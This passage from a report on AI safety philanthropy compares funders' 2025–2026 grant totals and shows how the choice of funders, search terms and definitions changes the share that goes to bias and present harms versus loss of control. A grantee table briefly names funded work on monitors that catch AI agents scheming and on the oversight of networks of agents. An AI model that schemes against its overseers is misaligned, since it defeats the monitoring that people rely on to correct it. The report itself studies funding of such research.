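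Outsiders can't confirm these totals from the grants listed on Coefficient Giving's website. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders by a platform that also makes grants, added up the lists. For 2025 it found 189 grants worth $324.3 million under the fund for AI and 43 worth $85.0 million under a broader fund for catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million matches neither the AI fund's total nor the combined total. That figure covers only some kinds of AI work, and the lists change as staff add and reclassify grants.

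The gap is much larger for 2026. By the fall, the two lists showed $286.9 million for the year, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August. Manifund found that they left out the Resolution grant, as well as a grant of more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI was close to tripling, but anyone who relied on the lists could conclude that it was falling.

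Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research instead of applications. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and the mathematics institute's grant was approved 12 days after the first conversation. Without a panel, there is no group discussion to make decisions more cautious, but a single grantmaker's view of a hazard has much more influence than it would on a panel.

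The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. One outside count sorted the recipients by how their websites described their work and put AI's share at about 86%. The share could be from 82% to 89%, because some recipients also work on other subjects. The count's "AI" category includes groups such as the Cornell laboratory for responsible AI, which the fairness reviewers supported, so the 86% is not the share for loss of control alone.

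In 2026 the fund recommended $63.13 million in its main round, more than twice the top of its estimated range. The freedom reviewers accounted for $31.22 million of this, compared with an estimate of $2–4 million, and the fairness reviewers for $8.02 million. Some recommended grants are never paid. Manifund reports that the organization running the round did not process some applications that reviewers had wanted to fund, and that the published total fell by about $1.4 million within two weeks.

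The two funders are also not fully independent of each other. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, funded $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. He is also backing Lightcone Commons, which succeeds the fund's software and is expected to give out about $45 million in its first round.

Manifund's estimates for the funders in its main table total about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Both totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and some of the entries are little more than guesses. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an estimate based on more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was still finalizing in June. The foundation had not named the recipients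 by November. A Manifund database itemizes only 9% of the $47 million it estimates another fund has ever given.

### Funders focused on present harms and the public interest

The best-known initiative on this side is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations announced in 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, culture, labor and security. The $500 million covers five years, so it averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

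The foundations in Humanity AI can give out most of their money through their own grants, such as the $10 million that the MacArthur Foundation announced in *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. Only part goes into a common pool. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the pool's first awards. Ten organizations got $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project that brings communities together in libraries to discuss how AI should be used. The other $10 million was for an open call.

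The winners include the AI Now Institute, for policy research on holding AI companies and users accountable, and the Pulitzer Center, for training journalists to report on AI. Most of the ten will spend the money on advocacy, reporting or public education. Some of this work may reduce bias or disinformation, but little of it resembles the research that CIFAR funds.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) moves further from research, ruling out projects that are mainly research "without advancing community leadership and action". It covers education, labor and culture but not democracy or security, so a project on disinformation in elections would have trouble fitting. Grants can range from $75,000 to $1 million. Unlike CIFAR, Humanity AI hasn't fixed in advance how much money will go to large or small grants, so the applications will affect the mix.

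Current AI is an international partnership to build free, public alternatives to companies' AI systems. In the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*, the partners announced an initial $400 million and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026), the French government put in €100 million, and other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. By July 2026, about a year and a half after its launch, Current AI had only just started spending.

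The partnership's work overlaps with the dialect project. Stanciuc illustrates its purpose with an Indian farmer whose language today's AI barely handles, and one of its aims is to widen access to local data. Better data could help speakers of neglected languages as much as a study of why existing tools fail them would. But a count of bias research would leave out money spent on such data, while a count of all spending on "fair AI" would include a good deal that has nothing to do with bias.

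Smaller funders sometimes publish better records. The European AI Fund's *Grantee Database* gives the amount, length and purpose of each grant. In January 2026, for example, the fund awarded €120,000 over two years to the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, partly to challenge discrimination in AI systems. An outsider could sort such entries by hazard without guessing what each project is about, though this grant again pays mostly for policy work.

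### What the AI Safety Fund chose

The AI Safety Fund came closer to covering both present harms and loss of control. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropic partners created it in 2023 with more than $10 million. In late 2024 it asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation, and synthetic content such as deepfakes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now manages the fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, that together received more than $5 million.

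The table below uses the same strict and broad counts as the table for the Canadian awards. It is less reliable because the announcement gives only project titles. The broad count is therefore also based on what the winning organization usually works on.

| Winner | Subject of the project | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that catch agents scheming | Loss of control | Loss of control |
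| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of agents | None | Loss of control |
| Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work with and without AI | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks from agents that use computers | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
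| Nemesys Insights | How much AI helps people with "ICS", probably industrial control systems | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and their attackers | None | Cybersecurity |
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting dangerous proteins | Biosecurity | Biosecurity |
| Faculty AI | Automated tests for biosecurity risks | Biosecurity | Biosecurity |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | None | Biosecurity |
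| SecureBio | Whether agents can do tasks that enable large-scale harm | None | Biosecurity |

On the strict count, there are three projects on cybersecurity, two on biosecurity and two on loss of control. On the broad count, there are four on cybersecurity, four on biosecurity and three on loss of control. Neither count includes a project on bias or disinformation, although there was a call on disinformation.  There was no call on bias.

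The missing deepfake project is informative because there was a call for such work, which rules out the usual explanation that nobody invited it. But few people may have answered that call, their proposals may have been weak, or the reviewers may have cared more about other hazards. A winner may also have applied through that call with a project whose title doesn't show its connection to deepfakes.

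The number of proposals on synthetic content would help narrow this down. Suppose there were exactly 100 proposals, each equally likely to win one of the 11 grants. If 25 were about synthetic content, there would be only about a 3% chance that none of them won. If ten were, the chance would be 29%, and the result would need no further explanation. The Frontier Model Forum presumably has the number, but its announcement doesn't give it.

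### Whether any private funder compares the whole range

None of the private funders described here openly invites work on bias, disinformation, cybersecurity and loss of control in the same competition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest in practice, since its fairness reviewers and its other reviewers consider many of the same applications. But applicants know that its main purpose is humanity's survival, and most researchers who work on speech tools would have little reason to apply.

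A German investor started the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026 with €50 million. Manifund reports that its subjects range from loss of control and cybersecurity to AI's gradual effects on human development and social behavior. Bias isn't listed, though an applicant might successfully argue that it fits under social behavior. The fund accepts applications all year and aims to respond to each within three weeks, so its staff mostly decide whether a proposal is good enough and don't have to rank it against proposals on other hazards.

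Other organizations fund work on both present harms and loss of control but keep the two separate. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people, but it takes no applications for AI safety work. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, which it chose through a separate program. The Packard Foundation has given to both the AI Safety Fund and Humanity AI.

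A foundation's board compares hazards when it decides how much to give each fund. It does this before any proposal exists, as CIFAR did with its separate calls, and outsiders see the amounts but not the reasons.

The two proposals from the start of the report would have very different prospects with private funders. The oversight project could go to Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or several others on Manifund's list. It would also fit Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), which, despite its general title, is a research agenda on misaligned models, better evaluations, and the oversight of very capable systems and groups of agents.

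The dialect project would have more trouble. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for people to start new safety organizations, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Humanity AI's open call might accept a project in which American students and teachers design and lead an evaluation of speech tools, but not a conventional study by a Canadian university laboratory. Some funders pay for technical research on other hazards and others pay for other kinds of work on bias, so technical research on bias can fail to qualify for either. Science agencies, universities and speech technology companies may fund some of it, so these records alone don't show that the subject is neglected.

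### How the definition of safety changes the shares

The share of AI safety money that goes to present harms depends on which funders count as AI safety funders. The table starts with Manifund's estimates for 2026 and adds the public-interest funders in two steps. It spreads Humanity AI's $500 million and Current AI's initial $400 million evenly over five years, though neither is likely to spend at a steady rate.

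| Which funders count | Total for one year | Share from public-interest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in Manifund's main table | $1.85 billion | 0% |
| Those plus Humanity AI | $1.95 billion | 5% |
| Those plus Humanity AI, Current AI and the OpenAI Foundation's community grants | $2.08 billion | 11% |

The 0% reflects the choice of funders, since Manifund set out to list those that work on AI safety as catastrophic-risk donors define it. The 11% overstates the share for present harms, because the OpenAI Foundation's community grants mostly help nonprofits explore how AI could strengthen their work, and much of Humanity AI's money will go to education and the arts. None of the three rows includes government science agencies or what companies spend on their own products.

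Funders also use the same words for different things. Humanity AI lists driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples under its "security" priority, but most researchers would call unfair lending bias. The AI Safety Fund's security calls were about hackers and biological weapons. A total of all grants labeled "security" would therefore include work on both discrimination and bioterrorism.

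The choice of search terms also changes the count. Only one of the 11 project titles from the AI Safety Fund, FAR.AI's, contains "safety". Five contain "agent", including two that the table above doesn't count under loss of control. Depending on the method, loss of control accounts for two (18%), three (27%) or five (45%) of the 11 projects. The Ford Foundation's descriptions of Humanity AI's first grants don't contain the words "bias", "discrimination" or "disinformation", so a search for those words would find no work on present harms.

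Counts of publications have the same weakness, and some can't show shares at all. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their collection with about as many ethics papers as safety papers, so it can't show which field is larger. Roytburg and Miller's totals depend on the keywords and conferences they chose, so they could leave out research on bias in speech tools that appeared only at a speech conference.

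A count of training places shows what new researchers are about to work on. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentors on offer at four AI safety fellowships and labeled each with research themes. Such a count can show whether the safety community is moving from, say, theory to the monitoring of agents, but not how the community compares in size with research on bias, because people who study bias mostly train elsewhere. It also counts what mentors offer, which may differ from what applicants want to do.

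A careful count would include its search terms, the number of projects found with each term, and a sample that two people had sorted independently. It would also report money and projects separately, because Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution and a $75,000 award from Humanity AI each count as one grant.

### What a list of grants cannot show

Even a complete list of grants would leave out the rejected proposals. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, each on either bias or loss of control, and awards one grant for bias and nine for loss of control. At least four explanations fit that result.

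| Explanation | Bias proposals received | Success rate for bias | Success rate for loss of control | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people applied | 10 | 10% | 10% | The number of applications on each hazard |
| The bias proposals were weaker | 50 | 2% | 18% | New reviewers who judge only quality also score them lower |
| Reviewers were prejudiced against bias research | 50 | 2% | 18% | New reviewers score both kinds equally well |
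| The funder wanted to concentrate on loss of control | 50 | 2% | 18% | A written decision about the split from before the review |

The number of applications distinguishes the first explanation from the other three. Some funders already publish totals, but they don't sort them by hazard. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a small program it houses, received 581 applications, screened out 143 and funded 33, just under 6% of the total. If Manifund also published how many applications on each hazard reached each stage, outsiders could see at which stage a category had dropped out.

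When a funder makes few grants, luck could also explain an uneven split. If 50 of the 100 proposals concerned bias and the funder drew ten winners at random, bias proposals would win three or fewer grants about 16% of the time, and one or none less than 1% of the time. A funder that makes ten awards a year would therefore usually need to combine several rounds to tell a moderate prejudice from chance.

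To tell whether proposals lost because they were weak or because reviewers were prejudiced, the funder would have to send a sample of winning and losing proposals to new reviewers and ask them to score only the methods and the team. The earlier test, in which only the hazard in a summary changes, would show whether the new reviewers' opinion of the hazard still affected their scores. The funder would also have to keep the original scores on each criterion, because a total doesn't show whether a proposal lost on feasibility or on impact.

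A deliberate choice is the easiest explanation to document because it needs no experiment. The funder only has to record the split it wants, and why, before the proposals arrive. Coefficient Giving says it will keep declining many good proposals to concentrate on its most important projects. A rejection from such a funder is weak evidence about a proposal's quality, so a record of rejections would be misleading unless it included the reasons.

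A funder may receive few applications because its call is narrow or because of its reputation. To check whether either is the cause, it could survey researchers who considered applying but didn't, or broaden one call and see whether the mix of applications changes. It could also compare the mix it receives with the number of active researchers on each hazard.

These methods work poorly for a funder that mainly finds its own projects to fund, because most of the projects it passes over never become applications. Coefficient Giving would instead need to record which projects its staff investigated, which they declined and which subjects nobody looked into. Its staff might have good reasons for never examining projects on dialect bias, given their focus on catastrophic risks, but a list of grants would look the same if they had examined twenty and rejected them all.

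Funders who share applications could learn more without collecting new proposals. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, so several sets of evaluators may judge the same project. If one funder's evaluators consistently rejected a kind of project that the others supported, the quality of the proposals probably wouldn't be the reason. But all of these funders draw mainly on people who already work on AI safety, so the comparison would reveal little about bias research unless a funder such as Humanity AI joined.
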